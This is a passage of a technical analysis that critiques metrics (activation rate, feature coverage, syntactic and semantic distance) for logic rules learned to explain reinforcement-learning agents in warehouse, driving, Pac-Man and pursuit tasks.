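| right | good shelf | goal east, distance ≥ 1 |
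| load | nothing | good shelf east, distance ≤ 0; good shelf south, distance ≤ 0 |
| load | bad shelf | goal west, distance ≥ 1; other robot west, distance ≤ 1 |

The rules derive more than one action in some states. For example, if an empty-handed robot has a good shelf one cell to the north and another two cells to the south, they derive both `forward` and `left`. Whichever action the robot takes, that action's activation rate rises, and deriving the other action doesn't lower either rate.

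Other states trigger no rules. Every rule for an empty-handed robot requires a good shelf in view. The robot sees at most 49 of the warehouse's 110 cells, so it must sometimes search with no good shelf in view, and no rule then applies. Veronese and colleagues attribute the low activation rates of the movement actions to the robot's ability to replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns. States without a visible good shelf may also contribute. In these states, the context contains little besides the fact that the robot is empty-handed, so no rule in this vocabulary could predict whether it will turn or drive on.

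### Counting the conditions

Feature coverage is the share of the conditions in a rule set that use a given feature. For a feature $f$, with $B_r$ the body of rule $r$,

$$\phi(f) = \frac{\sum_{r \in H} \text{number of conditions in } B_r \text{ that use } f}{\sum_{r \in H} |B_r|}$$

The calculation needs only the text of the rules. The agent, its traces and its rewards play no part once the learner has finished.

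The ten warehouse rules contain 24 conditions that mention a feature and 14 numeric comparisons, one for each distance. It is unclear whether the comparisons belong in the denominator of feature coverage. Veronese and colleagues include comparisons in the body of a rule, which would make the total 38, but the features' shares would then add up to only 63%. Another option is to credit each comparison to the feature whose distance it limits.

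| Feature | Mentions | Share of 24 feature conditions | Share of all 38 conditions | Share of 38, comparisons credited to features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ego` | 10 | 41.7% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| `good_shelf` | 8 | 33.3% | 21.1% | 42.1% |
| `agent` | 3 | 12.5% | 7.9% | 15.8% |
| `goal` | 3 | 12.5% | 7.9% | 15.8% |
| Comparisons | 14 | not counted | 36.8% | credited above |

Adding the comparisons to the denominator lowers every feature's share by the same proportion. Crediting them to features moves `good_shelf` ahead of `ego`. A paper that reports feature coverage should therefore state which version it uses.

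The shares also depend on how the designer divides the vocabulary into predicates, even when the division doesn't change what the rules mean. `ego` is a single feature with three possible values. If the designer had instead used separate predicates for carrying nothing, a good shelf and a bad shelf, they would have 4, 3 and 3 mentions. Each would make up at most 17% of the feature conditions, and `good_shelf` would have the largest share, at 33%. In the driving vocabulary, `obs_is_far` and `obs_is_close` get separate shares in this way, although both describe the distance to another vehicle.

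Veronese and colleagues also calculate coverage for each action separately, which is useful because a feature may matter for only one action. In the printed rules, `good_shelf` appears in 4 of the 8 feature conditions for turning left and in none for turning right. But splitting the conditions by action makes the counts very small. The single rule for `right` has two feature conditions, so `ego` and `goal` get 50% each, and adding a condition on a third feature would lower both to 33%.

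### Why frequency is not influence

Veronese and colleagues write that features with high coverage "can be considered critical for decision-making". However, a feature might, for several reasons, appear often in the rules without mattering much to the agent, or matter a lot but appear rarely.

Coverage gives every rule the same weight, however rarely it applies. Suppose a driving rule set has two rules for braking. One, with the conditions `obs_is_crossing` and `obs_is_close`, accounts for 99 of 100 braking steps. The other, with `same_lane` and `obs_front`, accounts for the remaining step. Each of the four features has a coverage of 25%. Weighting each condition by the number of steps on which its rule explains the agent's action would give the first two features 49.5% each and the other two 0.5% each. This would require the traces as well as the rules, but calculating activation rates already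 requires the traces.

A condition can also be true in every state where it could apply. Distances in the warehouse run from 0 to 3, so "distance ≥ 0" and "distance ≤ 3" exclude nothing. Four of the 14 printed comparisons are like this. If comparisons are included, these four count as much as any other condition, although deleting them would not change any derivation.

These comparisons are strange output for a program that looks for the shortest rules. Every distance in the rule set has exactly one comparison, so the search space may have required one, or comparisons may not have counted towards the length. In either case, the number of comparisons would follow from how the learner was set up and would not be evidence about the robot.

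A shortest-rule learner also distorts coverage when two features occur together. In the invented recording of twenty driving steps, a crossing car and a close car explained the braking equally well. If ILASP picks the braking rule with `obs_is_crossing`, that feature supplies one of the program's two conditions, so its coverage is 50% and that of `obs_is_close` is 0%. If ILASP picks the other rule, the figures reverse. The agent and the recording are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the learner's arbitrary choice. A team that followed the suggestion to treat low-coverage features as redundant might delete the feature that the network responds to.

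Repeating the search with a different random seed, or with a few traces left out, would help to detect this. If the coverage of `obs_is_crossing` swings between 0% and 50%, the recordings don't separate it from some other feature. Veronese and colleagues average over several training runs, but each run trains a new agent, so the variation between runs mixes differences between agents with arbitrary choices by the rule learner.

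Finally, coverage depends on which features are available. When the comparisons are left out, the shares always add up to 100%, so omitting an important feature such as speed makes the others look more important than they are. To measure a feature's influence, researchers would have to change it and observe whether the agent acts differently. Veronese and colleagues partly do this by shuffling the constants in the features, but they measure the effect on the rules' activation rate, not on the agent's choices.

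### What the rule for loading means

For the first `load` rule, Veronese and colleagues describe a robot one cell directly below a good shelf, but the printed conditions put a good shelf at distance zero to both the east and the south. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, a description by the simulator's developers, helps to decide between them because it states that a robot can load a shelf only from underneath it and that a robot without a load can drive under shelves. Most readers would take "one cell directly below" to mean one cell south of the shelf on the map, and a robot there cannot load it.

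The printed rule makes sense if the feature map records a shelf's position along each axis separately and labels an offset of zero as east on one axis and south on the other. A shelf in the robot's cell would then produce exactly the two facts the rule requires. One of the `left` rules also fits this reading. It requires a good shelf at distance zero to the south and at any distance to the west, which would describe a shelf in the robot's row, somewhere to its left on the map. But Veronese and colleagues don't state how they encode an offset of zero, so this is a guess.

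If the guess is right, the `load` rule can fire in the wrong place. Unlike the driving features, which name the vehicle, `good_shelf` has no identifier for the shelf, so the rule doesn't require its two conditions to refer to the same shelf. Suppose one good shelf is three cells north of an empty-handed robot, in the same column, and another is two cells west, in the same row. The first shelf produces "east, distance 0" and the second "south, distance 0", so the rule derives `load` although there is no good shelf above the robot. If the robot drives on, the rule's precision falls, but the activation rate for `load` doesn't include that step and could stay at 1.0 however often this happened.

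Their explanation of the first `forward` rule also relies on information that isn't in the rule. They write that by going forward the robot will move north and will then be able to load the shelf. This is true only if the shelf is in the same column and either the robot faces north or "north" in the features means straight ahead. The simulator gives each robot a heading, but none of the four features records it.

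The encoding also affects feature coverage. On the reading above, the two `good_shelf` conditions in the `load` rule together express a single fact, that the robot is under a good shelf. If the designer had provided one predicate for that fact, `good_shelf` would make up 6 of 23 feature conditions (26%) instead of 8 of 24 (33%), even though the robot would behave the same.

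## Formal analysis: syntactic and semantic distance between rule sets

Activation rate and feature coverage each describe a single rule set, while syntactic and semantic distance compare two, such as the rules learned from one agent early and late in training, or from two robots in the same warehouse. Veronese, Meli and Farinelli made such a comparison with a simpler measure in their 2025 Pac-Man study. An odd case from that study shows why it is useful to have two distances.

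### When the Pac-Man rules stopped changing

In the Pac-Man study, Veronese and colleagues trained an agent for 20,000 episodes in batches of 100. After each batch, FastLAS learned a new rule set from the best episodes (up to five on a small map, three on a large one), using a search space of 226 possible rules. On the 5% of steps where the agent explored, it favoured the moves these rules suggested.

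To find out when the rules settled, the researchers measured the normalised Hamming distance between each batch's rules and the final ones. A Hamming distance usually counts the positions at which two equally long lists differ, but here it presumably counts the conditions that appear in the rule bodies of only one set. The researchers divided this count by the number of conditions in the final set.

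The rules settled within 70 of the 200 batches on both maps. On the large map, however, the average over five training runs never reached zero, because in one run FastLAS kept switching between two rule sets. One of them was

```
move(Dir) :- caps_dist_leq(Dir, Dist, 1).
move(Dir) :- food_dist_leq(Dir, Dist, 1).
move(Dir) :- not wall(Dir), food_dist_leq(Dir, Dist, 2).
move(Dir) :- ghost_dist_geq(Dir, Dist, 4).
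```

and the other lacked the second rule. In words, Pac-Man moves in a direction if a power capsule is at most one cell away there, if food is at most one cell away, if there is no wall and food is at most two cells away, or if a ghost is at least four cells away.

The longer set has five conditions and the shorter has four, so they differ by one. The normalised distance is 1/5 if the longer set comes last and 1/4 if the shorter one does. The distance can also exceed 1. For example, an early set of six conditions that shares none with a final set of four is 10/4 = 2.5 away.

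Pooling the conditions of all the rules causes a worse problem. On the small map, the final set had two rules, one for food within one cell and one for a capsule within one cell. Compare it with this single rule:

```
move(Dir) :- food_dist_leq(Dir, Dist, 1), caps_dist_leq(Dir, Dist, 1).
```

The combined rule contains the same two conditions as the two separate rules, so the Hamming distance is 0. But it requires food and a capsule at the same distance in the same direction, which would probably never happen, while the separate rules fire all the time.

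### Overlap between rule bodies

In their 2026 paper, Veronese and colleagues replaced the Hamming distance with one based on the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ as the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For {forward, left} and {forward} it is 1/2.

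Syntactic distance applies the index to whole rule bodies, one action at a time. Write $\mathcal{B}_H(a)$ for the set of bodies of all the rules in $H$ whose head is action $a$. Then

$$\lambda(a; H_1, H_2) = 1 - J\big(\mathcal{B}_{H_1}(a),\, \mathcal{B}_{H_2}(a)\big)$$

and the distance between the full rule sets is the average over all the actions in $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\bar{\lambda}(H_1, H_2) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \lambda(a; H_1, H_2)$$

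This fixes the faults of the Hamming version. The result lies between 0 and 1 when it is defined, and it does not depend on which rule set came last. A rule with two conditions also no longer matches two rules with one condition each.

The two alternating Pac-Man sets share three bodies out of four, so their syntactic distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, but they make Pac-Man do exactly the same thing. If food is one cell away in some direction, that cell can't be a wall. The third rule fires whenever the second does, so the second adds nothing. Veronese and colleagues also concluded that the switching did not significantly change what the rules mean.

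The second rule is unexpected, because a search for the shortest rule set should drop a rule that covers no extra example. Perhaps nobody had set the penalties that make FastLAS prefer short rules, or the encoding differed slightly from its description in the paper. Either way, the switching probably came from the rule learner rather than from a change in how Pac-Man played.

### Small edits and large distances

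An extra rule is a mild case, because the other three still match. Consider two rule sets that each contain one braking rule:

```
slower :- obs_is_close(V, 20).
slower :- obs_is_close(V, 21).
```

The bodies differ, so their intersection is empty and the syntactic distance for `slower` is 1, the maximum. The two rules give different results only when the nearest vehicle is at least 20 but less than 21 units away. Replacing the second rule with one about a vehicle in the same lane would also give a distance of 1.

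Veronese and colleagues write that a high syntactic distance "may suggest divergent reasoning paths", but here both rules use the same feature and nearly the same threshold. The researchers suspect that differing constants make the rules for their two warehouse robots look less alike than they are.

An edit can change the text of a rule without changing what the program does. For example, one of the four printed `forward` rules for the warehouse contains the comparison "distance ≥ 0", which is always true. If it were replaced with "distance ≤ 3", which is also always true, the old and new versions would share three of five distinct `forward` bodies, giving a distance of 0.4 between programs that always agree. Renaming a variable or reordering the conditions could have the same effect if rules are compared as plain text.

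The size of the penalty depends on how many rules there are. If each set has $n$ rules for an action and $k$ of them differ, the distance is

$$1 - \frac{n-k}{n+k} = \frac{2k}{n+k}$$

Changing one rule in a set of ten gives a distance of 0.18, changing one in four gives 0.4, and changing the only rule in a set gives 1. ILASP looks for short rule sets, so the distance will often take only a few widely spaced values.

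The formula gives zero divided by zero for an action that neither rule set mentions, because both sets of bodies are empty. For example, if two driving rule sets have completely different rules for `slower` and `faster` and none for `idle`, the average distance is 0.67 when `idle` counts as perfect agreement and 1 when it is left out.

### Comparing what the rules derive

Semantic distance ignores the text of the rules. It gives both rule sets the same context $c$ and compares their answer sets:

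$$\delta(c; H_1, H_2) = 1 - J\big(AS_{H_1}(c),\, AS_{H_2}(c)\big)$$

For a collection $C$ of contexts, the score is the average:

$$\bar{\delta}(H_1, H_2) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \delta(c; H_1, H_2)$$

The same formula gives a distance for a single action once the rules for all other actions are deleted from both sets.

The alternating Pac-Man sets derive the same moves in every position, so their semantic distance is 0. The distance between the braking rules with thresholds of 20 and 21 should be small, since they almost always agree.

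If two rule sets have a syntactic distance of 0, they contain the same rules, so their semantic distance is also 0. A small nonzero syntactic distance doesn't guarantee a small semantic distance. Suppose one set has ten rules for `faster`, which together fire in 10% of contexts, and the other has the same ten plus the bare statement `faster`. They share ten of eleven bodies, so their syntactic distance is 0.09. But the second set derives `faster` in every context, so the two disagree in 90% of them.

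### Whether the context counts

An answer set includes the context's facts, so the formula, read literally, counts those facts toward the overlap between the two rule sets, even though they come from the feature map and not from the rules.

Suppose a context has six facts, and one rule set derives `slower` while the other derives `faster`. If the comparison includes the facts, the answer sets share six of the eight atoms in their union, so the distance is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. If it includes only the actions, the answer sets share no atoms, so the distance is 1. In general, when the comparison includes the facts, two rule sets that derive different single actions are $2/(k+2)$ apart in a context with $k$ facts.

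The number of facts can be large. In the driving vocabulary, the distance thresholds run from 0 to 100. If the feature map lists a fact for every threshold, a vehicle 30.5 units away is "far" for the 31 thresholds from 0 to 30 and "close" for the other 70. Ten such vehicles produce 1,010 facts, and the distance between a rule set that brakes and one that accelerates falls to about 0.002. The same disagreement would also weigh less in heavy traffic than on a quiet road, when it should weigh more if collisions are the concern.

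Veronese and colleagues probably counted only the actions when they computed semantic distance. They call the distance between opposing agents "very high" in Simple Adversary, a game in which two agents guard a landmark against a third. Each context in this game should have at least four facts, for two other agents and two landmarks, and there are four possible actions. If the facts were counted too, the distance could not exceed 4/8, even if one rule set derived every action and the other derived none.

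### When neither rule set derives anything

Leaving out the facts means the formula can again divide by zero. If neither rule set derives an action, the sets being compared are both empty and the formula has no value. This is common. For example, the warehouse rules never fire when the robot is empty-handed and no good shelf is in view. It is even more common in the version for single actions, because most contexts call for some other action.

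The braking rules with thresholds of 20 and 21 show how much the choice of convention matters. If the nearest vehicle is 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 99.5 units away in 100 contexts, both rules fire in the first 20, only the second fires in the next one, and neither fires in the other 79.

| Convention | Average semantic distance |
|---|---|
| Six context facts count in each answer set | 0.001 |
| Only actions count; two empty sets have distance 0 | 0.01 |
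| Only actions count; contexts with two empty sets are skipped | 0.05 |
| Only actions count; two empty sets have distance 1 | 0.80 |

All four numbers describe the same pair of rules. The paper's definitions do not specify a convention, so a team comparing its results with the published ones must take the convention from the accompanying code.

Treating two empty sets as identical is reasonable if deriving nothing in the same context counts as agreement, but it can hide a complete disagreement about a rare action. Suppose one rule set derives `load` in three contexts out of 100 and the other derives it in three different ones. Their distance for `load` is only 0.06, but it rises to 1 if the 94 contexts where neither derives `load` are skipped. Treating empty sets as identical also favors a learner that leaves an action out of both rule sets, since the distance for that action is then 0.

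Skipping the silent contexts and reporting how many there are would avoid both problems. A reader would then see that the distance for `load` is 1 and is computed from six contexts.

### Which contexts go into the average

The formula also does not specify where the contexts come from. The alternating Pac-Man sets have a distance of 0 in every position that can occur in the game. But a researcher might generate contexts by switching feature facts on and off at random, and some of these would put both a wall and food in the cell to the north. In such a context the longer rule set derives `move(north)` and the shorter one may not. The distance would then be above zero, although the rules are the same.

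Recorded contexts avoid impossible states, but how often each state appears depends on the agent that produced them. For example, an early and a late rule set for the driving agent might disagree completely when a vehicle is within five units and agree otherwise. If the early agent gets that close on 20% of its steps and the late agent on 1%, the semantic distance is 0.20 on the early agent's recordings and 0.01 on the late agent's.

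The distance also depends on whether repeated contexts are counted once or every time they occur. Suppose two rule sets agree on 900 recorded steps that all have the same open-road context, and disagree on half of another 100 steps, each with a different context. The distance is 0.05 when averaged over all 1,000 steps and about 0.50 when averaged over the 101 distinct contexts. The paper refers to a "set" of contexts, which in mathematics contains each element only once, but researchers may well mean every recorded step.

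Both averages are valid. Counting every step estimates how often the two rule sets would disagree on an ordinary drive. Counting each distinct context once gives unusual situations more weight, which may suit an engineer looking for faults.

To follow an agent through training, the researchers compare each rule set with the final one. This can hide changes between successive rule sets. Suppose the final set consists of the small Pac-Man map's rules for food and capsules, and one batch yields only the food rule while the next yields only the capsule rule. Each batch's rule set has a syntactic distance of 0.5 from the final set, so the curve stays flat even though the two batches share no rules. Also plotting the distance between successive rule sets would reveal the change.

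### Programs that are interchangeable

The simplest test of whether two logic programs mean the same thing is whether they have the same answer sets, but this is often too weak. For example, the rule `faster :- not slower` and the fact `faster` are two programs that each have the single answer set {`faster`}. If the fact `slower` is added to both, only the second still derives `faster`.

Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde (2001), in *Strongly equivalent logic programs*, studied a stricter notion of equivalence. Programs $P$ and $Q$ are strongly equivalent if, for every program $R$, $P \cup R$ and $Q \cup R$ have the same answer sets. Woltran describes this as the condition for faithfully replacing $P$ with $Q$ inside any larger program.

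Testing strong equivalence doesn't require trying every possible $R$. De Jongh and Hendriks explain in *Characterization of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs in Intermediate Logics* that a logic with three truth values is enough. Each atom gets the value 0, ½ or 1. The value of `not x` is 1 if `x` is 0, and 0 otherwise. A conjunction takes the lowest value among its parts. A rule holds if the value of its body is no higher than the value of its head. Two programs like the ones here are strongly equivalent exactly when the same assignments make all the rules hold in each.

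Set `slower` to 1 and `faster` to 0. The rule `faster :- not slower` holds, because its body and its head both have the value 0. The statement `faster` does not hold, so the programs are not strongly equivalent. A positive case is

```
slower :- close.
slower :- close, crossing.
```

If `close` is no higher than `slower`, then the lower of `close` and `crossing` is no higher than `slower` either. The second rule holds whenever the first does, so deleting it is safe in any program that contains both. The syntactic distance between the versions with and without it is still 0.5. A preprocessing step could delete such redundant rules before calculating the distance. *Discovering Classes of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs* looks for general patterns of interchangeable rules, which could help identify rules to delete.

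However, this test would not remove the extra Pac-Man rule. Let $R$ consist of the facts that there is a wall to the north and food one cell to the north. The longer rule set derives `move(north)` and the shorter one does not, so the two are not strongly equivalent. They are interchangeable in the game only because it never puts food inside a wall, but strong equivalence also covers situations that cannot occur in the game.

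A more suitable requirement is that the two rule sets have the same answer sets for every context that can occur. Logic programming researchers have defined several such weaker notions of equivalence by restricting what $R$ may contain, for instance to facts only. A semantic distance of 0 on a sample of contexts is evidence for this kind of equivalence but not proof, since the rule sets may differ on a context outside the sample. In a small grid world, a program could prove or disprove equivalence by checking every possible context.

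Equivalence of any kind is also yes-or-no. The braking rules with thresholds of 20 and 21 are not equivalent, and neither are a rule that always brakes and one that never does. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of how much the rules differ.

### How far apart two atoms are

The Jaccard index treats two atoms as either the same or different, but earlier work in inductive logic programming measured how much atoms differ. *Distance between Herbrand interpretations* (Nienhuys-Cheng, 1997) starts with a distance between single atoms, based on their structure and symbols, and extends it to sets of atoms to measure how closely a learned concept approximates a target. A Herbrand interpretation is a set of variable-free atoms taken to be true, such as an answer set.

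The extension to sets is a Hausdorff distance. For each atom in one set, find the nearest atom in the other; then do the same in the opposite direction, and take the largest of all these distances:

$$h(A,B) = \max\left\{ \max_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} d(a,b),\; \max_{b \in B} \min_{a \in A} d(a,b) \right\}$$

As an example, suppose the distance between two atoms is 1 if their predicates differ, and otherwise half the fraction of their arguments that differ. Then `move(north)` and `move(east)` have a distance of 0.5, and `slower` and `faster` have a distance of 1.

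Shared context facts do not lower this distance. In the example with six facts and two different actions, each fact has an exact match in the other set and contributes 0, so the differing actions alone set the Hausdorff distance, which is 1 however many facts there are. If neither rule set derives anything, the two answer sets contain the same facts and the distance is 0. This case needs no special convention as long as the context has at least one fact.

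But the Hausdorff distance depends only on the worst mismatch. Deriving one extra action gives the same distance as deriving three, if each is 1 away from everything in the other set. The distance also depends on how the designer writes the actions. If Pac-Man's moves were called `move_north` and `move_east`, with no argument, they would be 1 apart instead of 0.5.

A distance between atoms could also reduce the effect of changed constants by treating 20 and 21 as close. The illustrative distance above does not, since it only checks whether two arguments are identical. Ramon and Bruynooghe, in *A framework for defining distances between first-order logic objects*, work on distances for structured objects of this kind, intended for learning systems that group similar examples or classify a new example by comparing it with known ones.

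Earlier work has also compared rules by what they cover. *Coverage-based semi-distance between Horn clauses*, by Markov and Marinchev, proposes such a measure for Horn clauses, a family of rules without negation. Semantic distance applies a similar idea to whole rule sets and to the situations an agent meets.

### From rule sets to policies

Veronese and colleagues write that a low semantic distance indicates that two rule sets, "hence the corresponding policies", behave similarly. The inference from rule sets to policies needs more support, because two rule sets can match even when their policies differ, and the same policy can yield different rule sets.

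Given the invented recording of twenty driving steps, the learner could return the braking rule about crossing cars on one run and the rule about close cars on the next. The syntactic distance for `slower` would then be 1, even though both rules describe the same policy. The semantic distance would be 0 on the recorded contexts but would rise on new contexts where a car is close but not crossing.

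The opposite error is a distance of 0 between policies that act differently. For example, ten states could have the same vehicles in the same positions, with the agent's own speed running from 1 to 10. One car brakes at speeds 5 to 10, another brakes at speeds 1 to 6, and each idles at all other speeds. The driving features leave out speed, so all ten states have the same context, and each car produces six examples of braking and four of idling in it. The learner gets the same task both times and, unless it breaks ties at random, returns the same rules. Both distances are then 0, although the cars act differently in eight of the ten states.

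How well the rules fit their own policies limits what a distance between them can establish. For a common collection of states, define four shares:

- $p$ is the share in which the two policies choose different actions.
- $d$ is the share in which the two rule sets derive different sets of actions.
- $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares in which each rule set fails to derive exactly its own agent's action.

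If the policies differ in some state, then either the rule sets differ there too or at least one of them is wrong about its agent. The same argument works in reverse, so

$$d - e_1 - e_2 \;\le\; p \;\le\; d + e_1 + e_2$$

Suppose each rule set is right about its agent in 90% of the states and the rule sets differ in 5% of them. The policies could then differ in 0% to 25% of the states. If each rule set is right in only 30%, the inequality allows any value from 0% to 100%, so we can infer almost nothing about the agents from a small distance between the rules.

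Researchers with access to both networks can measure $p$ directly, without rules, features or a learner, by giving the networks the same states and counting how often their actions differ. Rules that fit both robots well can still help describe a difference, for example by showing that one robot turns in response to the goal and the other in response to the nearest shelf.

Researchers could also measure how much both distances vary when the policy stays the same. They could get this baseline by repeatedly splitting one agent's recordings in half at random, learning a rule set from each half and calculating the distances between the two sets. In the Pac-Man run that kept switching, the rule learner alone may have produced a syntactic distance of 0.25, so the same distance between two different agents on that map would be weak evidence that they play differently.

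## Computational experiments: the four metrics applied to trained agents

Veronese and colleagues did not measure such a baseline in their 2026 experiments. They saved agents at checkpoints during training, learned a rule set from recordings of the agents at each checkpoint, and plotted the four metrics against training time. They did this for the Intersection car, two robots in the RWARE warehouse, and the three players of a pursuit game called Simple Adversary.

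### The three tasks

The Intersection experiment followed one car through training, with a new rule set learned after every 100 episodes. It mainly illustrates the metrics.

In RWARE, the two robots share an 11-by-10 grid with 32 shelves, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Veronese and colleagues trained the robots with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using ten random seeds and about 30 million steps per seed. PPO trains a network that gives each action a probability, so the same robot can act differently in the same state.

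In Simple Adversary, two defenders and an adversary move around a square with two randomly placed landmarks, one of which is the goal. Only the defenders know which. They earn more reward when the closer of them is near the goal, and lose reward when the adversary gets near it. The adversary is rewarded for being close to the goal. Each player can move up, down, left or right. The features give the direction and distance of the other two players and of both landmarks. Veronese and colleagues also trained these players with MAPPO, using five seeds.

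### The driving agent

The activation rates for `slower` and `faster` were high and fairly stable, while the rate for `idle` stayed lower. Predicates for distance and for crossing vehicles dominated feature coverage, and those for vehicles in the same lane or directly in front hardly appeared.

The syntactic and semantic distances to the final rule set both shrank slowly during training, and the semantic distance fluctuated less. Veronese and colleagues conclude that the car's decisions settled while the wording of the rules kept changing slightly. This is plausible, but the syntactic distance would fluctuate more in any case, because replacing one rule in a short set changes that distance a lot. Each curve also has to end at zero, since its last point compares the final rule set with itself, so only the earlier part of the decline is evidence that the policy settled.

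### One action behind the warehouse score

The activation rate of the whole rule set rose from about 8% to almost 30% for both warehouse robots and levelled off before the return did. The rate for `load` grew strongly during training, while the rates for `forward`, `left` and `right` hardly changed.

These statements allow a rough estimate of the movement rates, which the paper's text does not give. Suppose the movement rates were exactly constant, so that `load` accounts for the whole rise:

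| If the whole-set score is | `load` at the end | Average movement action |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of the four action rates | 22% to 30% | under 3% |
| the average of the four action rates | 88% to 100% | 7% to 11% |

The paper defines the score as a sum, but Veronese and colleagues later describe the rate for `load` as high, which fits an average better. In both cases, the rules miss at least about nine in ten movements.

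Robots spend most of their time moving, so the rules may derive the robot's action on well below 30% of all steps. For example, if a robot loads on 10 of its 100 steps and moves on the other 90, and the rules derive 90% of the `load` actions and 10% of the movements, they derive its action on 9 + 9 = 18 steps.

The rising activation rate for `load` still suggests that loading has become systematic. An untrained robot tries to load almost anywhere, so no short rule can describe when it does so. The return curve alone could not show which action had become systematic. The return kept rising after the activation rate levelled off, so the robots were probably getting better at something the rules don't capture, such as finding routes or staying out of each other's way.

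Veronese and colleagues call `load` more specialised than the movement actions because no other action can replace it. But substitution can't fully explain the low movement rates, because turns can't replace `forward`, and its rate did not grow either.

The missing heading is another possible cause. PyPI's *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, the simulator's official page, states that robots can only rotate and move forward, and that each robot observes its own rotation. The network's input therefore includes the robot's heading, but none of the four features records it. Suppose an empty-handed robot has a good shelf two cells to its east on the map. It should drive forward if it faces east, turn right if it faces north and turn left if it faces south. All three cases produce the same context, so no rule in this vocabulary can distinguish them.

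For `load`, the heading doesn't matter. The robot only has to be beneath a shelf, which the features can express.

Veronese and colleagues find support for their explanation in Simple Adversary, where activation rates for movement were much higher. They argue that movements there go directly in the chosen direction and matter more for the task. But players in that game have no heading to leave out, so the missing-feature explanation predicts the same result. To decide between the two, researchers could add a heading predicate to the warehouse vocabulary and learn the rules again from the same recordings. If the movement rates rise sharply, the vocabulary was the problem. (If the features already give directions relative to the robot's front, the heading would add little. The paper doesn't specify this.)

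The vocabulary has a similar gap for putting shelves down. PyPI's page describes finding an empty location for a delivered shelf as a significant challenge, but no predicate describes empty locations. The printed rule for unloading a bad shelf requires a goal to the west and the other robot within one cell to the west. Robots may often unload near the goal and each other, but the rule can't require the empty location that makes unloading possible.

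### A strict search with partial coverage

The strict search that Veronese and colleagues describe would give every action a rate of 100% on the recordings it learned from, so a score of 30% is hard to reconcile with their description.

They may have run ILASP in its tolerant mode, learned from only some of the recorded steps, or calculated the rates on new recordings. The tolerant mode seems likely, because the strict task has no solution if a MAPPO robot turns left on one visit to a state and drives forward on the next. Two states that differ only in the robot's heading can cause the same conflict.

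In the tolerant mode, a low movement rate could mean that the penalties were too small to justify longer rules, that no rule in this vocabulary fits, or that the robot's movements are irregular. Veronese and colleagues treat the rate as information about the agent, which requires ruling out the first two possibilities.

### The adversary's vertical moves

In Simple Adversary, the defenders' rates for all four actions rose together. The adversary's rates for moving up and down fell to zero at some point in training. Its rate for moving right started higher than its rate for moving left, and the two were nearly equal by the end.

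Veronese and colleagues traced the zeros to the adversary, which had almost stopped moving vertically. They say the landmarks often lie roughly on a horizontal line, so the adversary moves back and forth between them while the defenders cover both.

The landmarks' random placement doesn't support this part of the explanation. Two random points in a square are as likely to line up vertically as horizontally. Their heights have a 19% chance of differing by less than a tenth of the square's side, and so do their horizontal positions. Something else must have made the adversary prefer horizontal movement, such as how the defenders positioned themselves or a habit from early training.

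The adversary's printed rule set at convergence also seems to conflict with the rates of zero for moving up and moving down, because it contains one rule for each action. A search for the shortest rules should include such a rule only if it explains at least one recorded step, which would make the rate for that action greater than zero. The rates may have reached zero only after this checkpoint, or Veronese and colleagues may have measured them on different recordings.

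They interpret the early difference between right and left as a bias in how the adversary moved. An activation rate can't measure this, because it divides by the number of times the agent took the action. An adversary that moves right once in a hundred steps can still have a rate of 100% for `move_right`. Counting the moves in the recordings would test for the bias directly.

The two printed rules for moving right also suggest that a high rate can come from very broad rules. They give distances in tenths of a unit, and the square is two units wide. One rule moves the adversary right if the first landmark is up to half a unit below it, and the other does so if that landmark is up to one and a half units above it. Neither rule depends on whether anything lies to the right. If the adversary and the landmark are at random positions in the square, one of the two rules applies about 70% of the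 time. These two rules don't direct the adversary towards a landmark, although Veronese and colleagues describe its rules as generally doing so.

### Two robots that seem to converge

During training, the semantic distance between the two warehouse robots' rule sets fell for every action except `right`, but the syntactic distance did not fall significantly. Veronese and colleagues conclude that the robots' policies became more alike, as they expected of robots that work together, but that the text of the rules still differed because the rules contained different constants.

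This is credible for `load`. If the rate for `load` was near 90%, the rules capture most of the times each robot loads, and the two robots load in similar situations. Some similarity is inevitable because loading works only beneath a shelf in the simulator.

The conclusion is much weaker for movement. In the example above, each rule set captured 18% of its robot's steps, so the two sets could agree perfectly or not at all, whether the robots acted alike or differently in every state. Veronese and colleagues dismiss the exception, `right`, as unreliable because its activation rate is low. By the same argument, they should be cautious about `forward` and `left`, whose rates also did not grow.

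The distance could even fall without any convergence. Suppose two unrelated rules for the same action each fire in 30% of contexts, independently of each other, and later in only 10%. The average distance depends on how the calculation treats contexts in which neither rule fires:

| Contexts in which neither rule fires | Each rule fires in 30% | Each rule fires in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| count as distance 0 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
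| are left out | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The rules are unrelated throughout, but they seem to converge under the first convention and diverge under the second. Rules may well fire less often as training goes on, since a skilled robot loads in fewer kinds of situation than a beginner. Publishing how often each rule set fires would let readers exclude this possibility.

Both distances kept changing after the return had levelled off. Veronese and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies were still changing. Agents can change their behaviour without earning more, but the rule learner can also produce different rules from similar recordings, as it did in the Pac-Man run that alternated between two rule sets. Comparing the actions of successive versions of the network in the same states would show whether the policies were still changing.

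### Defenders as different as opponents

In Simple Adversary, the semantic distance between the defenders and the adversary was very high, as Veronese and colleagues expected. But the two defenders' rule sets differed from each other nearly as much. The researchers suggest that each defender covered a different landmark.

The defenders plausibly divide the work, because only the one closer to the goal determines the positive part of the reward. The other is free to guard the second landmark and mislead the adversary. The recordings contain every player's position, so they could confirm this if they show one defender staying near the goal and the other near the second landmark in most episodes.

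High distances between all pairs of players could also come from rules that fit poorly. With four possible actions, two rule sets that each derive one action at random agree a quarter of the time, so their average distance is 0.75. If the measured distances are near this level, the similar results for teammates and opponents may reflect noise in both comparisons.

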